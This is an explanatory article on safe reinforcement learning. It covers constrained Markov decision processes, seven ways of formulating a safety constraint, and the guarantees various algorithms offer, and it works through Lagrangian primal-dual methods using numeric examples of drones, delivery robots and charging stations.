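# Safe reinforcement learning in autonomous systems, finance and resource management: how constraints are met and what is guaranteed

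## Reinforcement learning and the constrained decision process

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and reward, without being given correct answers. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that earned higher scores. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the controller must not exceed. For example, a car has to keep its distance from other cars, a fund may lose only so much, and a charging station has to stay within the rating of its transformer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defined the field as learning to maximise return where it matters to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The distinction between learning and deployment matters because a controller that behaves well once trained may have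 damaged a lot of equipment during training.

The learner is called the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step the agent observes the *state* (for a car, its own speed and the positions and speeds of nearby traffic), takes an *action* (steer, brake) and receives a *reward*, a single number. The environment then moves to a new state. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

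The agent aims to maximise the *return*, the weighted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards in a run. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The same policy usually produces different returns on different runs because of chance, so the standard target is the *expected* return, the average over many runs.

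During *training* the policy changes as the agent gains experience, and in *deployment* the finished policy chooses the actions, usually without further learning. Training can take place in a simulator, on the real system, or in one and then the other.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning models a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the designer has to include enough information in the state to predict what happens next. For example, a single photograph of a road is not enough for a self-driving car, because it does not show how fast the other cars are going.

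A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more *cost* functions c(s, a), each with its own *limit* d. A cost is a number received at each step, like the reward but kept apart from it, that measures harm or the use of a scarce resource. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost, discounted in the same way. The problem is then:

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

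The policies that satisfy the inequality form the feasible set, and the agent looks for the one in that set that collects the most reward. A policy outside the set is inadmissible however much reward it collects, and incurring only half the permitted cost does not make a feasible policy rank any higher.

Here is how three problems might look in this form. The numbers in the last column are illustrative.

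| Case | State | Action | Reward | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Own speed; positions and speeds of nearby traffic | Steering, acceleration | Progress towards the destination | 1 for each step spent closer to another vehicle than the safe distance | On average at most 0.01 such steps per trip |
| Portfolio | Current holdings, recent prices | New share of each asset | Change in value after trading fees | 1 for each day with a loss above 2% | On average at most 5 such days per year |
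| Charging station | Cars plugged in, their charge and departure times, electricity price | Power sent to each car | Charging income minus the electricity bill | Energy drawn above the transformer's rating | On average at most 1 kWh per day |

An average limit seems a slightly poor fit for the safe distance in the car row. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) treats that distance as a constraint that must hold at every step. Averages are the default because they are the easiest to compute with, but other kinds of limit exist.

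Constraints also change the form of the best policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a two-state example. In the left state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move right for a reward of 1. In the right state, it can only stay, for a reward of 1. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts. The constraint is that the average of a second signal must not fall below zero. This signal equals the reward, except that moving right scores −1.

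Suppose that 80 runs in every 100 start on the left. The 20 runs that start on the right contribute +20 to the second signal, which offsets 20 moves from left to right. An agent that always moves collects 100 in reward but violates the limit by a wide margin, while one that never moves collects only 20. The agent does best by moving in a quarter of the runs that start on the left, which collects 40 and meets the limit exactly. The optimal policy therefore chooses at random whether to move, and the right probability depends on how often runs start on the left. In an ordinary MDP neither complication arises, because some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting point.

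Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs with the general result that, when there are finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy exists that does not change over time, though it may have to randomise. If the transition probabilities are known and the problem is of moderate size, linear programming can find this policy. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies of the state-action pairs, and both the return and the cost are linear in them.

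Policies that choose actions at random are hard to get accepted in engineering, as Szepesvári points out, because someone will eventually have to explain why a car acted as it did. But if the policy must be deterministic, even checking whether one can meet the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly on every large problem.

### Exploration is itself a hazard

An agent that starts with no knowledge has to try actions whose consequences it cannot foresee. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. A car that made ten decisions a second with ε = 0.05 would take a random action every two seconds on average. García and Fernández describe most exploration methods as blind to the risk of actions, because they are designed to cover the possibilities efficiently, including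 those that end in damage.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks for safe reinforcement learning research, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail and could hit anyone standing nearby. A fence can keep people away from the arm, but a car in traffic or a trading system connected to an exchange can't be isolated this way.

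Trial and error does no harm in a simulator, and most of the field's successes have come from simulators. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that simulators would prove too crude for some problems, especially those involving people, and that training would have to move into the real world. They also acknowledge that the CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but not how to stay within the limits while looking for one, so they recommend reporting the average cost over the whole of training alongside the cost of the final policy.

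### Why a fixed penalty is not a constraint

A common shortcut is to drop the constraint and run an ordinary algorithm with r − w·c as the reward, where w is a weight. The first difficulty is choosing w.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reckless driving allows two extra trips a day at 10 each and causes one extra collision every ten days. The extra income is 20 a day and the extra fines average a tenth of the fine per day, so reckless driving is profitable whenever the fine is below 200. A designer who knew these figures could deter it with a fine of 300. If demand then rises and fares double, the break-even fine becomes 400, and a retrained car drives recklessly again. The designer would have to raise the fine to enforce the same acceptable collision rate.

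In practice, the designer does not know the break-even point either. Ray and colleagues note that no formula gives the correct weight for a desired level of safety before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing because the expected penalty for attempting the task outweighs the reward. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) describes the same problem.

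The range of penalty weights that work varies widely between problems. In a grid-world experiment in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked acceptably, while a weight of 0.001 had about as little effect as no penalty. That range is wide, but finding it still took an experiment. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a more difficult case from supervised learning, where at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding the right weight took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one. They add that weights rarely carry over from one task or architecture to another. Repeated training is a bigger problem for reinforcement learning on real equipment, because every extra run means another round of exploration.

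Even a perfectly chosen weight may not be enough to produce the correct policy. In Szepesvári's two-state example, adding the second signal to the reward with weight w makes moving right worth 1 − w and staying worth 0. For any w below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the limit. For any w above 1, it never moves and gives up half the achievable reward. At exactly w = 1, every policy scores the same, so the correct one-in-four policy is only one of many optimal policies.

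That is the easier case, in which the underlying problem is linear. Neural networks make the problem non-convex, and then it can happen that no weight gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues show this with the toy problem of minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin(x) equals ε. Minimising cos(x) + w·sin(x) instead leads, for every weight w, to one end of the interval or the other: x = π/2, which violates the limit, or x = 0, which satisfies it but makes cos(x) as large as possible.

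Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that a single reward signal can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists CMDPs among the challenges to it. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove that no fixed reward function can capture convex MDPs, a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. Their result does not rule out a penalty that changes during training, which is what Lagrangian methods use.

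Ray and colleagues also object that even a weight w that produces a perfectly safe final policy does not limit what happens before the policy is final. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit makes accountability easier because anyone can check it. Loosening that limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

*ROSARL* (2023) disputes this conclusion, arguing that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function and that constrained methods often set limits so loose that violations remain unacceptably frequent. It instead derives a penalty that provably minimises the probability of visiting unsafe states, and estimates that penalty during learning rather than using a fixed weight chosen by hand. It reports better results than existing baselines on continuous control tasks. This approach works well when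 some states are off limits. It is less useful for the charging station, which may draw power up to a stated level and would lose money by staying as far below it as possible.

The objection to cost functions is valid, however. Ray and colleagues concede that a badly specified cost produces an unsafe agent, just as a badly specified reward does. They reply that prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than goals do, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, such as a smoother ride, and object to them only when a requirement is non-negotiable.

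### From Altman's book to current surveys

Altman's 1999 book set out the theory of constrained decision processes for problems with known and fairly small models. Reinforcement learning researchers took a while to settle on this framework. García and Fernández's 2015 survey listed constraints as one of four ways to change what the agent optimises, along with worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria and other criteria taken largely from finance. A separate branch of methods kept the objective and changed how the agent explores, for instance with advice from a teacher.

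Four years later Ray and colleagues proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism, while OpenAI acknowledged that no consensus existed yet. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covered the deep-learning methods developed by then and noted that most applications of reinforcement learning were still simulations that ignored safety. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticized earlier surveys for classifying the methods but neglecting what exactly each one constrains. By 2026 Kushwaha and colleagues were calling the CMDP the prevalent formalism, and Bista (2026), in the open textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, teaches safe reinforcement learning as part of the regular curriculum.

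### Three questions about a guarantee

Papers in this field use the word "safe" for very different promises. Three questions sort them out.

It matters which quantity is limited, because a limit on an average can still allow very bad individual outcomes. An average of 0.01 collisions per trip could mean one collision in every hundred trips or one ten-car pile-up in every thousand. García and Fernández reproduce an example in which one policy has an expected return of about 311 but a worst case of about 44, while another has an expected return of about 310 and never falls below 310.

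Some methods keep to the limit from the first training step, while others guarantee it only for the finished policy, or only in the long run, if training converges. This difference may not matter for an agent trained in a simulator, but it determines whether the method can be used at all for an agent that learns on a live power grid.

The linear-programming solution requires known transition probabilities. Kushwaha and colleagues assume, as nearly everyone does, that at least one policy meets the limits, but a badly undersized charging station might have none. A policy that comfortably satisfies a constraint in training can still violate it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge about their own preferred approach. For example, if a charging policy was learned from last year's arrivals and an office block has since opened next door, its expected cost no longer reflects current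 demand.

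## Seven ways to state a safety constraint

A designer can limit other things than average cost. Wachi and colleagues collect seven formulations from the literature, which all maximise the expected return but differ in the condition a policy has to meet. In the formulas below, a run has steps t = 0, 1, …, T, the cost c(sₜ, aₜ) of each step lies between 0 and 1, E is an average over the runs a policy can produce, and P is a probability over the same runs.

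One example illustrates all seven formulations. A drone flies a 100-step delivery route past a no-fly zone, and each step inside the zone incurs a cost of 1. The drone stays outside the zone in 95% of runs, for a total cost of 0. In the other 5%, wind pushes it in at step 41 and it takes 20 steps to get out, for a total cost of 20. The cost limit is 2. Nothing is discounted (γ = 1), to keep the arithmetic simple.

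### Averages and probabilities

The *expected cumulative* constraint is the standard CMDP constraint:

E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

The drone's average cost is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is half the limit of 2, so its policy passes. Yet one run in twenty has a cost ten times the limit. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can violate safety in every run and still pass if the violations are small enough. For example, a second drone that cuts the corner of the zone for two steps on every flight has an average cost of 2, so it also passes.

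A limit on *expected visits to unsafe states* replaces the cost with a count. Write U for the set of unsafe states and 1(sₜ ∈ U) for a number that is 1 when the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise:

E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ ∈ U)] ≤ d.

This suits a robot that must stay out of certain places, such as parts of a disaster site. The drone's cost is already this kind of count, so the results are the same as before.

The *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe state at all:

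P[sₜ ∈ U for at least one t] ≤ δ.

Here the designer has to choose a probability δ instead of using the limit of 2. The windblown drone passes at δ = 5% and fails at δ = 1%. The corner-cutting drone enters the zone on every flight, so it fails at any δ below 100%. "Joint" means that the probability covers the whole run, which matters because an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps gives a 63% risk per run.

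The *expected cost at each step* has its own limit for every step:

E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₜ for every t.

The windblown drone's average cost over all runs is 0.05 at each of steps 41 to 60 and zero at every other step. If the designer spreads the budget of 2 evenly over all steps, each step's limit is 0.02 and the drone violates the constraint. If the designer instead divides the whole budget equally among those twenty steps, each one's limit is 0.1 and the drone satisfies the constraint.

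### Limits on every single run

The other three formulations are almost-sure constraints, which must hold with probability one. The *almost-sure cumulative* constraint applies the budget to each run separately:

P[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d] = 1.

The windblown drone fails, because only 95% of its runs stay within the budget. The corner-cutting drone passes.

The *almost-sure constraint at each step, with a fixed limit*, is

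P[c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d] = 1 for every t.

A limit of 2 would have no effect here, since no single step has a cost above 1. The useful limit is 0, which bans the zone, and both drones violate it. Wachi and colleagues connect this formulation with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where the agent has to stay safe while it is learning.

The *almost-sure constraint at each step, with a changing limit*, replaces the fixed limit d with a limit dₜ for each step t. A car whose speed limit varies along the road needs this version. If the authorities opened the no-fly zone during steps 50 and 51, the corner-cutting drone could satisfy the constraint by crossing the zone then.

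| Formulation | Limit in the example | Windblown drone | Corner-cutting drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | 2 | Passes (1) | Passes (2) |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | 2 | Passes (1) | Passes (2) |
| Joint chance constraint | 5% | Passes (5%) | Fails (100%) |
| Expected cost at each step | 0.1 at steps 41–60, otherwise 0 | Passes (0.05) | Fails (1 at two steps) |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | 2 | Fails (20 in some runs) | Passes (2) |
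| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit | 1 at steps 50 and 51, otherwise 0 | Fails | Passes |

The formulations cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. For example, an almost-sure budget of 2 allows the drone that always enters the zone, because its total cost never exceeds 2, but rules out the drone that rarely enters, because its cost sometimes does.

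An agent can only apply a limit at each step if it can predict whether an action will exceed it. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates explicit constraints, such as storage capacity, which the agent can check with a formula before acting, from implicit ones, such as network latency, where it has to learn how its actions affect the constrained quantity.

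The same survey includes a formulation that is missing from the list of seven, a chance constraint on the total cost of a run:

P[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) > d] ≤ δ.

A chance constraint is perhaps the most natural way to express the objection to the windblown drone, which breaks its budget in 5% of runs. But it is hard to work with, because the probability of breaking the budget depends on the full distribution of run totals rather than on an average, and the set of acceptable policies is generally nonconvex. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, show that the difficulty is more in the computation than in the amount of data needed. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the data needed to estimate the return grow as they do in an ordinary MDP. Certifying safety adds a term proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is a safety margin below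 the permitted probability. Their proof assumes that the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state, that each action has only a few possible outcomes, and that some solver can do the planning.

### Which formulations can replace which

Some formulations convert easily into others. Setting the cost to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere turns the expected number of visits to unsafe states into an expected cumulative cost. A fixed limit is a special case of a changing limit. The almost-sure budget becomes a changing limit at each step if that limit is the budget remaining in the current run. Wachi and colleagues conclude that two formulations cover most of the others: the expected cost at each step covers the expected totals, and the almost-sure cost at each step with a changing limit covers the other almost-sure constraints.

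An expected total cannot, in general, be converted into limits at each step that are fixed in advance, as the definition requires. Each limit in the conversion equals the average budget that the policy has left at that step, so it depends on the policy being examined. A fixed schedule that admitted every policy with an average total of 2 would have to allow a cost of 1 at every step, because some policy might incur that cost there. It would then also admit a drone that spent its entire flight in the zone, with a total of 100.

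These conversions also require that costs are never negative. If a charging station could earn credit by feeding power back to the grid, it might exceed its budget at noon and be back within it by evening. That day would violate a rule that checks the remaining budget at every step but satisfy a rule on the daily total.

An almost-sure budget implies the same limit on the average, since an average cannot exceed the largest value. The reverse is not true, as the windblown drone shows, but an average limit does restrict bad runs a little. If costs are nonnegative and average 1, Markov's inequality implies that at most one run in twenty can have a cost of 20 or more, and the drone example reaches that bound exactly.

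### The union bound

A chance constraint is awkward to optimise because the probability of at least one bad step is not a sum of separate terms for each step. Wachi and colleagues, following a 2015 paper by Ono and colleagues on robotic space exploration, put a limit on expected visits in its place. They rely on the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the events are "the state is unsafe at step t", so

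P[sₜ ∈ U for at least one t] ≤ Σ P[sₜ ∈ U] = E[Σ 1(sₜ ∈ U)].

The equality holds because the average of a number that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. So a policy meets the chance constraint at δ if its expected number of visits is at most δ.

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps can be too cautious. For the windblown drone, the probability of a bad run is 0.05, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1. A designer who would accept a 5% risk has to keep the expected number to 0.05. With 20 unsafe steps in each bad run, that allows only one bad run in 400. The probability and the expected number are equal when no run contains more than one unsafe step, as when a crash ends the run.

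Chen and colleagues give a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for the chance constraint, both based on the average share of steps that a policy spends in safe states. A share of at least 1 − δ/(T + 1) is sufficient, and a share of at least 1 − δ is necessary. The two thresholds are equal only when δ = 0. For δ = 5% and 100 steps, they are 99.95% and 95%. The windblown drone narrowly meets the chance constraint, but its share of 99% lies between the thresholds, so the share alone is not enough to show this.

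They also show that using the stricter threshold reduces the achievable reward by at most about λδ, where λ is the rate at which the achievable reward rises as the threshold loosens. The bound assumes that the policy class can represent every possible policy, and λ can be large where the constraint is hard to meet. As an alternative to the substitution, they derive a formula for the gradient of the probability itself, so that standard gradient methods can work on the chance constraint directly.

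Discounting weakens the argument, because late visits then count for less than one each. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) derive a correction in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. By their formula, a discounted limit designed to keep the risk at 5% guarantees only that it stays below about 8.6% for a run of 100 steps with γ = 0.99. They give a stricter limit that restores the 5% guarantee, but they still discount in their experiments because it produced better policies.

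### Which algorithms carry a guarantee

In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues list algorithms by formulation in a table and mark whether each has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training, after convergence, or neither. The counts below cover the table's online methods, which learn by acting in the environment.

| Formulation | During training and after convergence | Only after convergence | Neither |
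|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | 1 (DOPE) | 5 (including CRPO and CVPO) | 12 (including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian) |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | 1 | 1 (SMBPO) | 2 (CISR and Recovery RL) |
| Joint chance constraint | 4 (including CCDP) | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost at each step | 2 (OptLayer and SLUCB) | 1 (SCPO) | 0 |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | 0 | 2 (Sauté RL and Simmer RL) | 0 |
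| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | 7 (including SafeLayer and RL-CBF) | 1 | 0 |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit | 2 (LSVI-NEW and MASE) | 0 | 0 |

The "neither" column contains the field's best-known methods. CPO, or constrained policy optimization, restricts each policy update to respect the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty on cost to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used general algorithm. These are also the easiest methods to obtain. The table records which algorithms come with the field's shared software libraries, and none of the 17 online methods with a training-time guarantee does, so a user has to find the original authors' code, if they released any.

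The marks in the table do not show what each proof assumes. One of the four chance-constraint methods, for instance, requires the designer to know the system's dynamics in advance, and the dynamics must be linear and unchanging. The table also lists six offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recorded data. All six count as safe during training because they never touch the real system, but three (COptiDICE, CPQ and CDT) have no guarantee for the policy they produce. Oddly, one 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues appears under two formulations, with a training-time guarantee under one and only a guarantee after convergence under the other.

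Only one of the 18 online methods for expected cumulative cost has a training-time guarantee, though later work has begun to add more. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to satisfy the expected constraint at every training iteration with a stated confidence. Mestres and colleagues extend this aim to a wider class that includes chance constraints. They prove that, if the first policy is safe, any violation during training stays below a bound with high probability. Part of the bound comes from systematic errors in the estimates, and the rest shrinks as the learner collects more runs per update. The confidence falls in proportion to the number of updates, and they acknowledge that their robot experiments did not meet all the assumptions. Even where such a guarantee holds for expected cost, it applies to the average cost of each intermediate policy, so the windblown drone would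 satisfy it throughout training.

Other extensions concern computation. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "anytime" in a different sense, to mean that the running total must stay within a limit at every moment of a run. When costs are nonnegative and undiscounted, this is equivalent to the almost-sure budget. Finding even an approximately optimal policy that strictly obeys such a limit is NP-hard, but the problem becomes tractable if the policy may exceed the limit slightly. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient method for finding near-optimal deterministic policies under expected, almost-sure and anytime constraints. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) adds chance constraints, again allowing a small overshoot. A designer can leave room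 for the overshoot by setting the limit slightly below the real one.

### Logical rules and variance

Some requirements concern the order of events, such as "do not enter the zone before clearance arrives" and "after a low-battery warning, eventually land". Linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually", can state these rules exactly. A cost function can capture the first rule only if the state records whether clearance has arrived. Wachi and colleagues mention such rules but do not include them in their seven formulations. They note that these rules led to shielding, in which a separate component blocks actions that would break a rule.

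A limit on the variance of the return is mainly of interest in finance, because variance is related to the Sharpe ratio, the expected profit divided by the standard deviation of profit. Unexpected gains raise the variance just as losses do, so a fund can break the limit by having an unusually good year.

### Choosing a formulation

A designer can start by asking whether good runs make up for bad ones. They do for a charging station that pays for excess energy by the kilowatt-hour, because one day with 5 kWh of excess and four days with none cost the same as five days with 1 kWh each. An expected cumulative constraint describes this harm correctly, and a stricter constraint would reduce income for no benefit.

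Nineteen safe flights do not make up for the drone hitting someone on the twentieth. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) therefore replaces the aggregate constraint with a requirement of safety at every step, adding that the best aggregate limit varies from task to task. For such harms, the choice is between a chance constraint and an almost-sure one. Almost-sure constraints usually reduce reward more, as Wachi and colleagues point out, and sometimes no policy can satisfy them. If a strong enough gust can push the drone into the zone whatever it does, the designer has to move the route or accept some probability of entry. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the survey, describes chance constraints as often more pragmatic than the usual expected ones. However, someone must then choose an acceptable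 probability, which may be uncomfortable when the harm is an injury.

A joint chance constraint treats one step in the unsafe zone as being as bad as twenty. That is reasonable for a crash but not for an overheating transformer, where the damage grows with time. To guard against rare but very large total costs, the designer can use a chance constraint on the total, or limit its conditional value at risk, which is the average over a stated worst fraction of runs.

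Many systems need more than one type of limit. The lay summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a self-driving vehicle that must never run out of fuel (an anytime constraint), should keep its carbon dioxide emissions low on average (an expectation constraint), and may suffer heavy wear only with a small probability (a chance constraint). A single policy has to satisfy all three.

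## Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods find the penalty weight λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess it beforehand. They train the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it while the average cost is below. The theory is easiest to follow when the designer knows the transition probabilities, because the right λ can then be calculated.

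### Solving a known model

The unknowns of the linear programme for a known model are the numbers ρ(s, a), each the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. In the version in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), adapted here to costs, the programme maximises the total reward Σ r(s, a)ρ(s, a), keeps the total cost Σ c(s, a)ρ(s, a) at or below d, and imposes one balance equation for each state s′:

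Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a).

The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side adds the probability of starting there, β(s′), to the arrivals from states on the previous step. Once a solver has found the best ρ, the policy takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a)/Σₐ ρ(s, a). It can take any action in states it never visits.

A hypothetical delivery robot chooses one speed for each trip. A fast trip earns 10 and has a cost of 4, a slow trip earns 4 and has no cost, and the average cost per trip must not exceed 1. If the robot goes fast on a share p of its trips, it earns 4 + 6p on average at an average cost of 4p. The best permitted share is therefore p = 0.25, which earns 5.5, compared with 4 for always going slow. Always going fast would have an average cost of four times the limit.

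The robot has to mix two fixed rules, "always fast" and "always slow". In general, with *n* constraints, an optimal policy needs to mix at most *n* + 1 deterministic policies. For long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this classical bound by counting only the constraints that bind at the optimum, and counting overlapping ones once. A robot with ten limits, only one of which binds, would still need just two rules.

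### The multiplier as a price

The *Lagrangian* combines the return and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, maximising L over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc, because the remaining term λd is constant. For the robot, L = 4 + λ + (6 − 4λ)p, so going fast is better when λ is below 1.5 and going slow is better when it is above 1.5.

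The *dual function* D(λ) is the largest value of L at a given λ. It is never lower than the best return achievable within the limit, because any policy that respects the limit has L at least as large as its return. For the robot, D(λ) is the larger of 10 − 3λ and 4 + λ. It equals 10 at λ = 0, falls to its minimum of 5.5 at λ = 1.5, and rises again to 6 at λ = 2. The minimum equals the best return from the linear programme. The multiplier at the minimum is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit is loosened slightly. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 per trip, for example, would let the robot go fast half the time and earn 7, which is 1.5 more.

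The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest bound and the true optimum. Here it is zero, but only because the robot may randomise its speed. If it had to use the same speed on every trip, the best permitted return would be 4 and the lowest bound would still be 5.5, so the gap would be 1.5.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, although it is nonconvex in the policy and nonconvex problems often have one. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition. In the robot example, the slow speed satisfies this condition because its cost is 0 and the limit is 1.

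Their proof works with the frequencies ρ instead of the policy. For any two policies, a third policy can match any weighted average of their frequencies, and its return and cost are then the same weighted average of their returns and costs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the limit d. For the robot, that function is 4 + 1.5d until d reaches 4, and then stays at 10. By a standard theorem, concavity and Slater's condition together make the duality gap zero.

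The argument covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues therefore require a network that can come within ε of any policy's action probabilities in every state. The frequencies ρ, scaled to add up to 1, are then off by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ = 0.99. They conclude that an expressive enough network loses almost nothing.

That conclusion concerns the best policy the network could represent, which training may not find. Computing D(λ) requires finding the best policy for a given λ, which Paternain and colleagues call intractable for general policies. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the same theorem that constrained learning is fundamentally no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the search for the multipliers. In the robot example, though, fast and slow trips are worth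 the same at the correct multiplier of 1.5, so even an agent given that multiplier has no reason to go fast on exactly a quarter of its trips.

The theorem also fails when the policy has to meet its limit under the worst of several possible transition models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability lies between two bounds. The duality gap in this example is positive, but it is zero when the two bounds are equal. The worst model can change with the policy, so a mixture of two policies no longer has the average of their worst-case returns.

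### Learning the price by trial

An agent without a model can search for the price by alternating two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, and then updates

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. Methods of this kind are called *primal-dual*, because they adjust the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together.

Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0, uses α = 0.2 and always switches fully to the better speed. A slow trip is always worth 4.

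| Round | λ | Value of a fast trip, 10 − 4λ | Choice | Cost minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | Fast | +3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 7.6 | Fast | +3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5.2 | Fast | +3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | Slow | −1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.6 | Slow | −1 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 4.4 | Fast | +3 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Slow | −1 | 1.8 |

From round 8 on, the last four rounds repeat forever, one fast and then three slow. The robot never settles on the right policy and instead alternates between one that breaks the limit and one that earns less reward than the limit allows. Over each cycle, though, it averages a reward of 5.5 and a cost of 1 per round, which is exactly the optimum.

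The average cost meets the limit because the multiplier λ stays bounded, even if individual policies exceed the limit. As long as λ does not hit zero, each update adds α times the excess cost to it, so the total excess over T rounds equals the change in λ divided by α. The robot's λ never goes above 2, so its total excess never exceeds 2/0.2 = 10. The average excess is therefore at most 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and at most 0.01 after 1,000.

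### The average policy and the last policy

Most convergence proofs for primal-dual methods concern the *mixture policy*, which picks uniformly at random among the T policies from training. If T is large enough, the mixture achieves the optimal return and meets the limit, both to within a chosen error. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that almost nobody uses it because the operator would have to store every policy from training and because the guarantee covers only the average over the random choice. Any single policy may therefore break the limit badly. If an operator drew one of the robot's policies and installed it permanently, there would be about a one-in-four chance that the robot would go fast on every trip and incur four times the permitted cost.

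In practice, people deploy the last policy, called the *last iterate*. For the robot, that is either "always fast" or "always slow", depending on when training stops. Lu and colleagues show that a standard primal-dual method keeps oscillating in the same way on a choice between two actions with one constraint.

One remedy is *entropy regularisation*, which rewards the policy for randomness with a bonus of τ times the entropy of the action probabilities. The best policy for a given λ is then unique and changes smoothly with λ. With τ = 1, the robot's best response is to go fast with probability 1/(1 + exp(4λ − 6)). Starting from λ = 0 with the same step size as before, the multiplier now settles near 1.77 within ten updates, and the robot goes fast on a quarter of its trips. The multiplier differs from its value without the bonus because it must offset the bonus too, but here the policy is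 the correct one. In larger problems the bonus can shift the policy slightly, so proofs that guarantee a smaller error have to use a smaller bonus.

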